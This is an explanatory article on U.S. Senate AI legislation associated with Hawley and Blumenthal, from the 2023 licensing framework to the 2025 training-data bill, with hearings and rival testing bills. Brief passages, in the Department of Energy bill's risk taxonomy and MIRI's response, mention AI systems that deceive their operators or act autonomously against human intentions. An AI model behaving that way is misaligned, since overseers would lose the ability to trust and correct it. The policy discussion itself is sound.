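# The Hawley–Blumenthal AI bills that followed their 2023 licensing framework

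## The two senators and their 2023 licensing framework

U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, have jointly proposed a series of federal laws on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. Their first broad proposal was the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a one-page outline from September 2023. Its first item was licensing, which requires a company to get permission from a public body before building or selling a product. In 2025 the senators introduced three bills that took different approaches. One would let people sue companies that train AI on their data without consent. Another would require developers of the most capable models to submit them to testing at the Department of Energy. The third would ban AI companions (chatbots that simulate a personal or emotional relationship) for minors.

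### How they came to work together

Axios, in *Scoop* (2023), described Hawley as a right-wing populist and Blumenthal as a liberal, and called their alignment on technology unusual. Both senators studied at Yale Law School and served as state attorney general, an office that enforces state law in court, including consumer protection law.

Blumenthal was Connecticut's attorney general from 1991 to 2011. According to the biography on his Senate website, he helped end tobacco marketing aimed at children and helped lead a coalition of all 50 states that reached child-safety agreements with social networking sites. Hawley was Missouri's attorney general from 2017 to 2019, according to C-SPAN's *Josh Hawley*, and entered the Senate in 2019. *Josh Hawley*, a profile by the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' association, lists investigations of Google and Facebook among his work as attorney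 general.

In 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley led the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Blumenthal was its chair because Democrats held the Senate majority, and Hawley was its ranking member, the leader of the minority party's members. The subcommittee usually dealt with online privacy and companies' use of personal data, and from May 2023 the two senators used it to hold hearings on AI.

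On 7 June 2023, three months before the joint framework, Hawley published five principles of his own, which his office listed in *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023). He wanted people to be able to sue companies for harm from AI models. He also wanted to bar companies from harvesting sensitive personal data without consent and from deploying or promoting generative AI to children, and to block AI technology moving between the United States and China. Licensing came last. The joint framework covered all five subjects but put licensing first and used milder wording on two of the others. It called for "strict limits" on generative AI involving children instead of a ban, and for consumer "control" over personal data instead of a ban on taking it without consent. On both points the bills of 2025 are closer to Hawley's June list.

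Hawley and Blumenthal began working together as leaders of the privacy and technology subcommittee and continued after they left those posts. Republicans won the Senate majority in the 2024 elections, and in February 2025 Marsha Blackburn (Republican, Tennessee) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat, Minnesota) took over the subcommittee's leadership. Hawley became chair of the Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, as the Senate Judiciary Committee announced in *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress*. Blumenthal sits on both subcommittees.

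### What the framework proposed

The senators announced the framework on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling. The full text, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, has five parts: licensing, legal accountability for harms, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

The framework would have required companies to register with a new independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose" models or models used for high-risk purposes. Its example of the first was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March and which was one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its example of the second was facial recognition. Because the second category depended on a model's use rather than its capability, a small firm selling face-matching software to police forces could have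 needed a licence even if its model was far less capable than GPT-4.

To get a licence, a company would have had to register information about its models and maintain four programmes:

- risk management
- testing before deployment
- data governance, meaning rules for how the company collects and handles data
- reporting of adverse incidents

The oversight body could have audited companies that applied for licenses. It would also have tracked the technology and its economic effects, including those on employment. The senators wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, to stop the industry from capturing its regulator or exchanging personnel with it. They also suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside the new body. Blumenthal explained at a hearing that month that both men had "a deep and abiding affection" for the enforcement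 powers of their old office. His office published the remark in the transcript *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

The senators' one-page framework left several of the hardest questions open. They set no test, such as the amount of computing power used in training, for when a general-purpose model counts as sophisticated. They mentioned both registration and licensing but did not explain whether a company would need one licence or a new one for each model. They named no penalties and no grounds for refusing a licence. The licence conditions covered the developer's conduct rather than the model's performance. A company would have had to test a model before deployment, but nothing in the text barred it from releasing one that did badly. An oversight body would presumably have had the power to block release, since a licence, unlike a registration,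 can be refused, but a bill would have had to state that power explicitly.

The framework would also have made AI companies liable, both to the oversight body and to private plaintiffs, when their systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognised harms. Congress would have clarified that Section 230, the main liability shield for online services, does not cover AI. It would also have directly prohibited some harms that were already appearing: sexually explicit deepfakes of real people without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

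On national security, the senators proposed export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations. Their transparency proposals would have required developers to disclose essential information about training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate models. Users would have had a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system. Providers would have had to watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means, and the oversight body would have run a public database of models and serious incidents.

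The last part covered consumers and children. A company using AI for consequential decisions would have had to tell the people affected, especially when a decision went against them, and they could have asked for a human review. The single clause on children called for strict limits on generative AI but specified no ages, products or penalties. Child protection and liability were thus in the senators' programme from the start, while licensing was in the framework but left out of their later joint bills.

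The framework had some support in the industry. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called it "a strong and positive step", according to *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, an endorsement by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favoured licensing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already told the subcommittee that he supported licensing and an independent agency. IBM and Google had argued against a new oversight office, Kang (2023) reported in the New York Times article *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*. Kang also reported that the pair planned to introduce bills from the framework, and Blumenthal hoped to have legislation ready by the end of 2023, but the framework never became a bill.

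### Legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. In a negligence case, the most familiar example, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby caused harm. Most American tort law is state law, which judges have built up case by case and legislatures have amended.

Congress can leave enforcement of a new duty to a federal agency or to state attorneys general, who have limited staff and may choose not to act. It can also add a private right of action, which lets individuals sue under the law. Companies tend to fight such provisions hard because they cannot predict how many suits will follow. Axios noted in June 2023 that attempts to regulate social media through private rights of action, consent rules for data and age limits had all failed so far in the face of aggressive lobbying. Hawley and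 Blumenthal took up the same three tools for AI in 2025.

Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal law, shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. If a user posts a defamatory comment on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum. This rule is hard to apply to chatbots because the company's own model writes the answer, which makes it hard to call someone else's content, but the model learned from other people's text and responds to a user's prompt. In June 2023, before the framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove this protection from generative AI.

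Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state one. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, or set a federal minimum that states may exceed. The choice matters for AI because states have passed AI laws while Congress has debated. Preemption can be traded for federal safety rules. A Senate draft of September 2026 would have overridden state AI laws, but it would also have put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

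### How a bill moves through the Senate

The Senate normally refers a new bill to the committee with jurisdiction over its main subject, and most bills get no further. The committee's chair decides which ones receive a hearing or a vote. Subcommittees can hold hearings but cannot send a bill to the full Senate, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Blumenthal's subcommittee post in 2023 therefore let him hold hearings on AI legislation but not advance it. That power lay with the chair of the full Judiciary Committee, who was then Dick Durbin (Democrat, Illinois) and has been Chuck Grassley (Republican, Iowa) since 2025.

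A committee amends a bill and votes on it at a meeting called a markup. Members often adopt a substitute amendment, which replaces the whole text. The bill keeps its number, but its contents may be quite different from what the sponsors introduced, so it matters which version a supporter or critic was discussing. If a majority of the committee votes to report the bill, it goes onto the Senate's calendar, a list of measures eligible for debate, though many bills on the list never come up.

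From there a bill can pass in two ways. The faster is unanimous consent. A senator asks the Senate to pass the bill, the presiding officer asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the bill passes within minutes without a recorded vote. Any senator can block this by objecting. Party leaders usually check for objections by email beforehand, and a senator who signals one has placed a "hold" on the bill.

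On the slow route, a simple majority cannot end debate on a bill, so opponents can prolong it indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate requires cloture, which takes the votes of three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. The cloture vote typically comes two days of session after the request, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. Opponents can filibuster the motion to take up a bill as well as the bill itself, so supporters may need 60 votes twice. Final passage takes only a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2026), notes that this process uses up scarce floor time and discourages the majority leader from calling up a bill without bipartisan support. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, called bipartisanship a crucial first step in the Senate. A Republican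 and a Democrat who sponsor a bill together have taken that step, but they still need either floor time from the majority leader or no objection from any other senator.

The House of Representatives must then pass identical text, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The 119th Congress, in which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their 2025 bills, ends at noon on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and must go through every stage again.

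### The bills that followed

- **21 July 2025:** Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367), the data bill, which would create a right to sue over the use of personal data and copyrighted works in AI training. Senator Hawley's office announced it in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025).
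- **29 September 2025:** The pair introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), the testing bill, with a programme for advanced AI systems at the Department of Energy, as Axios reported in *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). It contains an evaluation mandate, a rule that developers must submit models to testing, whether or not the result decides if they may release them.
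- **28 October 2025:** They introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act (S. 3062), or GUARD Act, on chatbots and minors.
- **1 October 2026:** Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported a bill from Hawley and a different Connecticut Democrat, Chris Murphy. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

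## Hearings and testing proposals in 2024

In 2024 Blumenthal and Hawley worked together on AI mainly through hearings of the privacy and technology subcommittee, which covered journalism in January, election deepfakes in April and safety inside AI companies in September. The September hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). Other senators wrote proposals for evaluating powerful models, one of which included a licence.

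### Journalism and election deepfakes

The subjects of the January and April hearings came up again in September. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), published on the news site Tech Policy Press, is a full record of that hearing. Senator Klobuchar complained that AI developers may train models on journalists' work and then reproduce it without credit or payment. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who had worked at Google, answered that journalists should at least receive compensation when their work is in the training data. The 2025 data bill addressed the same complaint.

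David Evan Harris, who had worked on election interference at Facebook and its parent company Meta, recalled that the April hearing had covered two ways of identifying AI-generated content. Watermarking adds a visible label or a hidden signal to an image, recording or text. Digital fingerprinting stores a unique identifier for a file in a database, so online services can recognise copies.

Hawley also had a bill with Klobuchar to ban deepfakes that impersonate election candidates. It would have required platforms to remove such material and exposed the people who posted it to liability. Klobuchar had a separate bill with Senator Lisa Murkowski (Republican, Alaska) to require labels on AI-generated political material. Both bills had sponsors from both parties and had cleared the Senate Rules Committee, but Klobuchar said that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, objected to them and that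 she doubted they would reach the floor before the November election.

### What former insiders said about safety practice

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), Blumenthal presided over the insiders' hearing on 17 September 2024. Mitchell and Harris testified, as did Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, and William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years on methods for controlling AI systems.

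Toner (2024) wrote in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that in some companies the launch date determines how much safety work gets done, and that a clear safety standard should determine the launch date instead. Blumenthal asked her for examples, and she gave two from press reports. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve releases of OpenAI's products, but Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. After Toner had left, OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it, and people inside OpenAI worried that the company had not fully kept its safety commitments.

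Saunders likewise said that OpenAI often promised customers a shipping date first, then fitted the safety work into the time that remained. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) also reported long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways to control systems more capable than their supervisors, no longer existed. Its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources.

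Harris and Mitchell talked more about careers. An employee who prevents a harm has no visible result to show at a performance review. Mitchell said that people who work on safety and ethics are therefore promoted more slowly and seldom reach positions where product decisions are made. Both Meta teams that Harris had worked on no longer existed.

Hawley asked Toner whether Altman had been accurate when he told the subcommittee in 2023 that OpenAI tested every new system extensively and brought in outside experts before release. She replied that one could accurately describe the company that way. But she was concerned about who decided how much testing was enough, and under what incentives, because OpenAI set its own standard while racing its competitors.

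The witnesses presented only one side of the case. Blumenthal noted that all four had left companies over safety concerns, and no current employee of OpenAI, Google or Meta was there to answer them. Saunders's evidence on security is the strongest because he described weaknesses he could have exploited himself.

### What the witnesses asked for

Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers. Toner explained that existing protections may not apply when an employee reports a dangerous practice that breaks no law, as was usually the case in AI. Saunders said that departing OpenAI staff had been told they would lose their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

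Saunders made the most far-reaching testing proposal, asking Congress to require third-party tests before and after a model's deployment, with the results shared. He called the oversight body and transparency rules in the 2023 framework important steps towards this. Later in the hearing, he favoured rules that would apply only once testing showed that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, so that companies would know the requirements in advance.

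Toner listed six measures and called them light-touch:

- transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems
- federal funding for research on measuring AI and making it safe
- independent audits
- whistleblower protections
- more technical expertise in government
- clearer rules on liability

Her list included a federal authority to license auditors. Mitchell asked mainly for research funding and for mandatory documentation and disclosure. Only Harris argued for licensing AI companies and their systems, along with liability and reliable labelling of AI-generated content.

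Senator John Kennedy (Republican, Louisiana) pressed Harris on what good a licence would do. Harris compared AI developers to lawyers and doctors, who can lose the right to practise if they violate their profession's code. Kennedy pointed out that government would need an agency to enforce such a code, and asked why existing tort and contract law was not enough. Toner answered that the law did not make clear which of the companies behind an AI product should be responsible when it causes harm. She said the nearest comparison was liability for faulty software, which many experts thought had worked poorly. Kennedy's questions raised the choice between requiring permission in advance and relying on lawsuits afterwards, which Hawley and Blumenthal also faced in their later bills.

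Blumenthal still supported licensing. In his opening statement he listed a "licensing regime" for companies engaged in high-risk AI development among the framework's principles, and he told colleagues he hoped to have bill text very shortly. At the end of the hearing he compared the standards he wanted for AI to the Food and Drug Administration's requirement that new medicines be safe and effective, which would be a stricter rule than anything in the framework.

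Hawley praised Blumenthal's opening statement and said he had little to add. He then asked about OpenAI's honesty and whether competition with China was a good reason to avoid regulation. He neither mentioned licensing nor distanced himself from the proposal, so his remarks are weak evidence of whether he still supported it.

OpenAI and Anthropic had just agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to their models for testing before and after release. Toner and Mitchell welcomed the agreement, although Toner warned that outsiders would find it hard to judge because much of the testing would happen in private. The agreement was also voluntary and covered only two companies.

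### The Romney framework: a licence for each release

Four other senators had already proposed compulsory evaluation. Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) and Angus King (independent, Maine) sent a framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group on 16 April 2024, according to *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024). It dealt with the extreme risks that AI would help someone carry out a biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attack.

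The rules would have applied to frontier models, the most capable models of their time. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), available in full in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, sets two conditions. The model must have been trained using more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps by a computer), a threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It must also be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The sponsors expected the rules to cover only models that did not yet exist, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Jack Reed).

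The proposal would have required companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power to vet their customers and report big purchases. A developer would have had to notify the oversight body before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to have it evaluated and obtain a licence. Licences would have been tiered, so a low-risk model might qualify for open release while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers.

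The senators left open who would run the system. They offered four options: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a coordinating body modelled on the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. They cited the Energy Department's high-performance computing, national laboratories and experience with classified information as points in its favour.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, praised the framework but found it too narrow. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI argued that the framework should also cover autonomous systems that people cannot control, since these could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well.

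### The December bill: release unless the government objects

On 19 December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan (Democrat, New Hampshire) introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S. 5616). They kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added radiological threats to the list of risks. They chose the Commerce Department to house a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, which would have reported to an under secretary with national security experience.

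The bill replaced the licence with a review that worked as follows:

1. The office would design an evaluation. It would measure how far a model raised the danger above a baseline, defined as what a person could do without access to such a model.
2. The developer would run the evaluation itself before deployment, notify the office and send in the results.
3. The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. It could demand further material from the developer.
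4. If the office found that the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks, it could prohibit deployment. It would have to explain its decision, and the developer could ask for another review or appeal to the secretary of commerce.

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. Other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

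Developers therefore did not need approval to release a model, though the government could block the release. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Senator Maggie Hassan's office called the evaluation a "take-home test" and promised a "presumption of approval". The bill does not contain that phrase, but it has much the same effect because a model is forbidden only after the reviewing office acts. The bill does not expressly require developers to wait during a review, although the commerce secretary could have set timelines by regulation.

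The bill had two other gaps. It defined deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so a company could have used a dangerous model internally without a review. The office also could not have required tests for anything beyond the listed threats. The office would have had to study new and unforeseen risks every two years, but the evaluation would still not have covered MIRI's concern about loss of control.

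Romney presented the bill as a starting point for Congress and the incoming Trump administration. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapsed when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

Murkowski and Joe Manchin (independent, West Virginia), who chaired the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, had introduced a different kind of bill, the Department of Energy AI Act, on 10 July 2024. It mainly proposed a research programme in which the department would assemble scientific data, build computing systems and develop its own AI models. It would also have set up at least eight research centres at national laboratories.

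One part of the programme would have required the energy secretary to evaluate and mitigate the safety and security risks of AI systems, in consultation with defence, intelligence, homeland security and commerce officials. The only specific task in this part was to draw up a taxonomy of risks relevant to the department's work. The taxonomy had to cover AI help with nuclear, chemical and biological threats, malware, and the production of classified information. It also had to cover AI systems that deceive their operators or act autonomously against human intentions, the kind of risk that MIRI had wanted the Romney group to add.

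The bill authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total, for the whole research programme, and reserved no share for risk evaluation. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money in a separate law. By comparison, the December bill authorised $50 million for the Commerce Department's review office.

The sponsors saw the 17 national laboratories as a ready-made institution, pointing to their more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, some of the country's most powerful computers, and large stores of classified and unclassified data. The Department of Energy also maintains the nuclear stockpile, so its staff have direct knowledge of one of the threats in question. In *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (Office of Senator Lisa Murkowski, 2024), Manchin argued that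 using existing laboratories would be faster and cheaper than starting from scratch. These are good reasons to give the department a technical role, but they do not show that it could regulate private companies, and the bill did not give it that power.

The Energy Committee approved the bill on 19 November 2024, according to FYI's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a tracker from the American Institute of Physics. The version the committee sent to the Senate kept the risk programme, added vulnerability to cyberattack and other emerging risks to the taxonomy, and dropped the $2.4 billion authorisation. This bill also lapsed at the end of the Congress.

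### How these designs differed from the 2023 licence

| Proposal | Models or companies covered | Who would test | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 framework | Developers of "sophisticated" general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | The company | Implied by the power to refuse a licence |
| Romney framework, April 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or built for certain dangerous fields | Not specified | Yes, through a licence for release |
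| Department of Energy AI Act, July 2024 | No duties on private developers | The Energy Department | None |
| Romney bill, December 2024 | Much the same models as in April | The developer, using a government test | Yes, by prohibition after a review |

Blumenthal and Hawley's licence depended on the company's conduct, while the Romney group's proposals focused on whether the model's safeguards were good enough. This would have given the government a clearer reason to refuse a release, but for a much narrower range of AI systems. The Romney proposals would not have covered facial recognition, which the 2023 framework did, or a specialised biology model that took less computing power to train, however dangerous it was.

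The change between April and December matters as much as the difference from 2023. A licensing system keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, whereas the December bill would have let the model through if officials did not act. An understaffed office would therefore have weakened control rather than delayed releases.

Neither 2024 bill would have required the third-party testing that Saunders had asked for. The December bill would have required developers to test but let them run the test themselves, under the commercial pressure that he and Toner had described. The Department of Energy AI Act would have funded expertise outside the companies but given the department no right to demand a model. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill combined an obligation on developers with a testing programme at the Energy Department.

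## The right to sue over data used to train AI

Hawley and Blumenthal's data bill of July 2025 relies on a new federal tort instead of a licence or a government test, and it gives no agency a role. Blumenthal argued in the announcement from Senator Hawley's office that consumers need their own legal tools so they don't have to depend on government enforcement alone. The bill came out the same week as a White House AI plan that Axios thought unlikely to deal with copyright.

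### What the tort covers

The main rule in the U.S. Senate's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) is that anyone who "appropriates, uses, collects, processes, sells, or otherwise exploits" a person's covered data without express, prior consent is liable to that person. The plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness, as in a negligence case, or any intent to harm. Covered data includes:

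- information that identifies, describes or relates to a specific person, or that someone could reasonably link to them, such as an IP address, a location, a fingerprint or a browsing history
- information that a company infers from such data, such as a prediction of what someone will buy
- any work that an individual generated and that copyright protects, whether or not anyone has registered it

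The bill would let people sue over works whose copyright they never registered. The Copyright Act currently requires registration before an infringement suit, as the National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) pointed out, and many people never register what they write or photograph.

The bill's definition of exploitation expressly "includes" two activities of AI companies: training a generative AI system, and generating content that imitates a person's covered data or draws substantially on it. But the definition isn't limited to these activities, and liability falls on "any person" whose conduct is in or affects interstate or foreign commerce, which covers almost any business. Despite its name, the bill is therefore a general privacy law with provisions on AI. A shop that keeps customers' purchase histories to send them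 offers would need their consent, as would a website that logs IP addresses for advertisers. On a literal reading, a newspaper would also need a politician's consent to publish a profile of them, since it uses information about a specific person. The bill has no exemption for journalism, research, public records or small firms.

Only individuals can sue under the bill, so a newspaper company could not sue an AI developer, although its journalists could. The bill does not say that the person who created a work must still own the copyright. A novelist might therefore be able to sue over AI training that her publisher had licensed, unless a court decided that the work was no longer her data.

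### What counts as consent

A company would have to prove that it had consent. The bill defines consent as a clear, affirmative act, made in advance, that shows freely given and informed agreement to the specific use. Consent would be void if the company got it by coercion or deception, or if the company made it a condition of using a product and then used the data for more than the product reasonably needs. A photo-storage service, for example, could ask for permission to store and back up pictures. But if it also required customers to let it train an image generator on their pictures before they could open an account, their consent to the training would be void.

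The rules are stricter when data passes to or from a third party. The company would have to name each third party in a notice separate from its privacy policy and terms of service, and make sure the person saw and acknowledged it. A link would not be enough. The National Law Review noted that the bill does not specify whether a "browsewrap" agreement, which treats continued use of a site as acceptance of its terms, could count as the person's consent. The bill requires an affirmative act, which makes that unlikely.

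A company that deals directly with its customers could meet these conditions. They would be much harder to meet for text and images gathered from the open web, where a developer often cannot tell who made something or how to reach them. Requiring consent would effectively ban training on much of that material.

### Damages and access to the courts

A successful plaintiff could recover the greatest of actual damages, three times the defendant's profits from the plaintiff's data, or $1,000. The plaintiff could also recover legal fees and costs, as well as punitive damages, which the bill does not cap. The court could also issue an injunction ordering the defendant to stop. Anyone who aided and abetted the misuse would be liable too.

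The $1,000 minimum would determine what most people could recover. If a model earned $10 billion in profit and a court divided that equally among 100 million people whose data went into it, each share would be $100, and three times that is only $300.

Few people would hire a lawyer over $1,000, so the bill protects class actions, in which many plaintiffs sue together. Companies' terms of service often send disputes to a private arbitrator and bar customers from joining a class action. The bill would make both kinds of clause unenforceable against claims brought under it if the customer had agreed to them before the dispute arose. A judge, not an arbitrator, would decide whether the bill applied. Arbitration provisions in union contracts would largely remain in force.

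The minimum adds up quickly. If 500,000 people won a class action, it would come to $500 million. For 100 million people it would be $100 billion, before punitive damages and legal fees. But a court would have to settle several questions before a company owed anything like that:

- **Use:** The claimants would have to show that the company had used their data, and the bill does not make developers disclose what they trained on. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch (Democrat, Vermont) reintroduced three days later, would let people demand such records by subpoena.
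- **Consent:** The company could try to prove that some or all of the claimants had validly agreed.
- **A common case:** If the claimants had agreed to different terms at different times, a judge might find their claims too varied for one class action.
- **Injury:** In federal court, plaintiffs need a concrete injury, and a bare breach of a statute is not enough. The bill also allows suits in state courts, which have their own rules.
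- **Timing:** The bill does not say whether it covers training that took place before it became law. Courts usually presume that new liability applies only to later conduct.
- **Counting:** The text appears to set $1,000 per person, but a plaintiff with several works or several kinds of data might argue for more.

The bill would leave existing state law in place and would not block any state rule that gives people greater rights or remedies. A company could therefore face claims under both state and federal law for the same conduct.

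### The hearing on pirated books

Hawley argued for the bill at a hearing of his crime subcommittee on 16 July 2025, five days before he introduced it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026), the official transcript, records that Durbin and Welch took part; Blumenthal was not present.

Most of the evidence concerned Meta. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for authors who were suing the company, said it had downloaded well over 200 terabytes of pirated books and articles. Meta used torrenting, a form of file-sharing in which users typically upload material while they download it, and Pritt said it had uploaded more than 40 terabytes. According to Pritt, the company had assigned two people part-time to seek licences, decided this would take too long, and turned to pirate sites. The decision to train on one of them, Library Genesis, went up to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

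Hawley displayed internal messages in which Meta engineers discussed the downloads. One wrote that using pirated material "should be beyond our ethical threshold". Others discussed keeping the traffic off Facebook's servers so that nobody could trace it to the company. Pritt had a client's case to argue, but the messages came from Meta itself. They are good evidence that some employees thought the downloads were wrong, but weaker evidence of a crime, because criminal infringement requires knowledge that the copying is illegal. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the senators that the judge in the case had also seen advice from Meta's lawyers on whether fair use allowed the copying.

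The novelist David Baldacci testified that his son had asked ChatGPT for a plot in Baldacci's style, and that in about five seconds it produced three pages with elements of nearly every book Baldacci had written. Michael Smith, an economist of digital markets at Carnegie Mellon University, summarised a survey of more than 40 peer-reviewed papers, which found that piracy reduces creators' income and investment in new work. That research was about consumers downloading pirated works instead of buying them, so Smith was arguing by analogy when he claimed that AI training does similar harm.

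No witness spoke for an AI company. Bhamati Viswanathan, a law professor at New England Law, wanted developers to pay for licences but said this would not necessarily require new legislation. The hearing was almost entirely about works taken from pirate sites, but the bill would also forbid training on a lawfully bought book. Hawley extended the complaint to personal data only in his closing remarks, when he asked why "a working guy who puts something on Facebook" should have it taken.

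### The fair use objection

AI companies' main defence in copyright cases is fair use, which allows some unauthorised uses of protected works, as Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) explained. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose.

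Two federal judges in California applied these factors to generative AI in June 2025, and both ruled that training was fair use in the cases before them. In a suit brought by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup accepted the training but found that the company had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training and left open the claim that it had distributed pirated copies. He also suggested that developers could lose other cases if AI-generated works flooded the market and displaced human ones.

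At the July hearing, Lee defended both rulings on training. He argued that a model learns statistical relationships among words from millions of works, and that neither group of authors had shown that the models produced infringing copies of their books. He counted 44 pending lawsuits and asked Congress to wait for the courts, citing the national interest in staying ahead of China. Hawley replied that the gains would go to corporations at the expense of American citizens. He said that if the law allowed what Meta had done, "we need to change the law."

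The National Law Review concluded that the bill would make the fair use defence effectively "meaningless". Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, but the bill creates a separate claim and lists consent as the only defence. It mentions neither fair use nor the Copyright Act. A developer could therefore win a copyright case and still lose under the bill over the same training. The bill would also cover uses outside AI, such as quoting a novel in a paid review or selling a parody without the copyright owner's consent. It makes no exception for these uses, though courts might protect them under the First Amendment.

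The sponsors evidently intended this result for AI training. Their announcement does not discuss fair use, but the first purpose it lists is to bar companies from training on copyrighted works. IPWatchdog's *Hawley-Blumenthal Bill Aims to Rein in AI Companies’ Use of Copyrighted Works* interpreted Hawley's use of the Meta messages as an argument that Congress need not wait for the courts, because the companies already knew they were breaking the law. That argument is reasonable for pirated works, but it does not explain why a company that paid for a book should also lose the defence. A narrower bill could have denied fair use only to companies that trained on pirated copies.

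### The Anthropic settlement and the ROSS ruling

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial in December 2025 over the pirated library, with potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company settled for $1.5 billion instead. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Some authors and publishers had opted out and were suing separately.

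ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that the settlement pays about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. The payment per book is three times the minimum in the data bill, which undercuts Hawley's statement that AI companies had left creators with "zero recourse". Existing law already offered a strong claim over pirated books. The bill would add more for people whose works are unregistered or were lawfully acquired, and for anyone whose complaint is about personal data.

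The settlement did not resolve whether training itself is lawful. Anthropic said Alsup's ruling in favour of training "remains the law today", but a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

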